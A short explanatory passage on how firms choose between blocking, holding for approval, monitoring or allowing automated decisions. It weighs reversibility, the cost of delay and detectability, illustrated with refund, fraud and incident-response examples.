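These examples suggest the choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm a delay would cause, and whether a check can recognize a wrong action before it happens.

| Features of the decision | Best approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule can recognize the breach from the request and current records | Block it | A refund above $200 |
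| Hard to undo, and waiting costs little | Hold it, or wait for approval | A refund to new bank details |
| Easy to undo, and waiting costs a lot | Let it run, monitor it and cap the total | Disconnecting a hacked computer |
| Errors show up only over many decisions | Monitor it, and release changes in stages | A new rule for bill credits |

If someone outside the firm can influence a decision, the firm should assume that the decision will be harder to undo than it looks. For example, a customer who gets store credit with a forged receipt will probably spend it before the next morning's audit. The shop can't tell dishonest customers from honest ones, so it might hold the credit when the account is new or the claim is unusually large, and issue it at once otherwise.

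The hardest decisions are urgent, irreversible and difficult to check. Ghanem says the machine shouldn't make them. When the decision is about a payment to a stranger, following that rule costs the firm only a sale. In an emergency, help may come too late, so a firm that gives the decision to a person has to keep somebody available who can make it in time.
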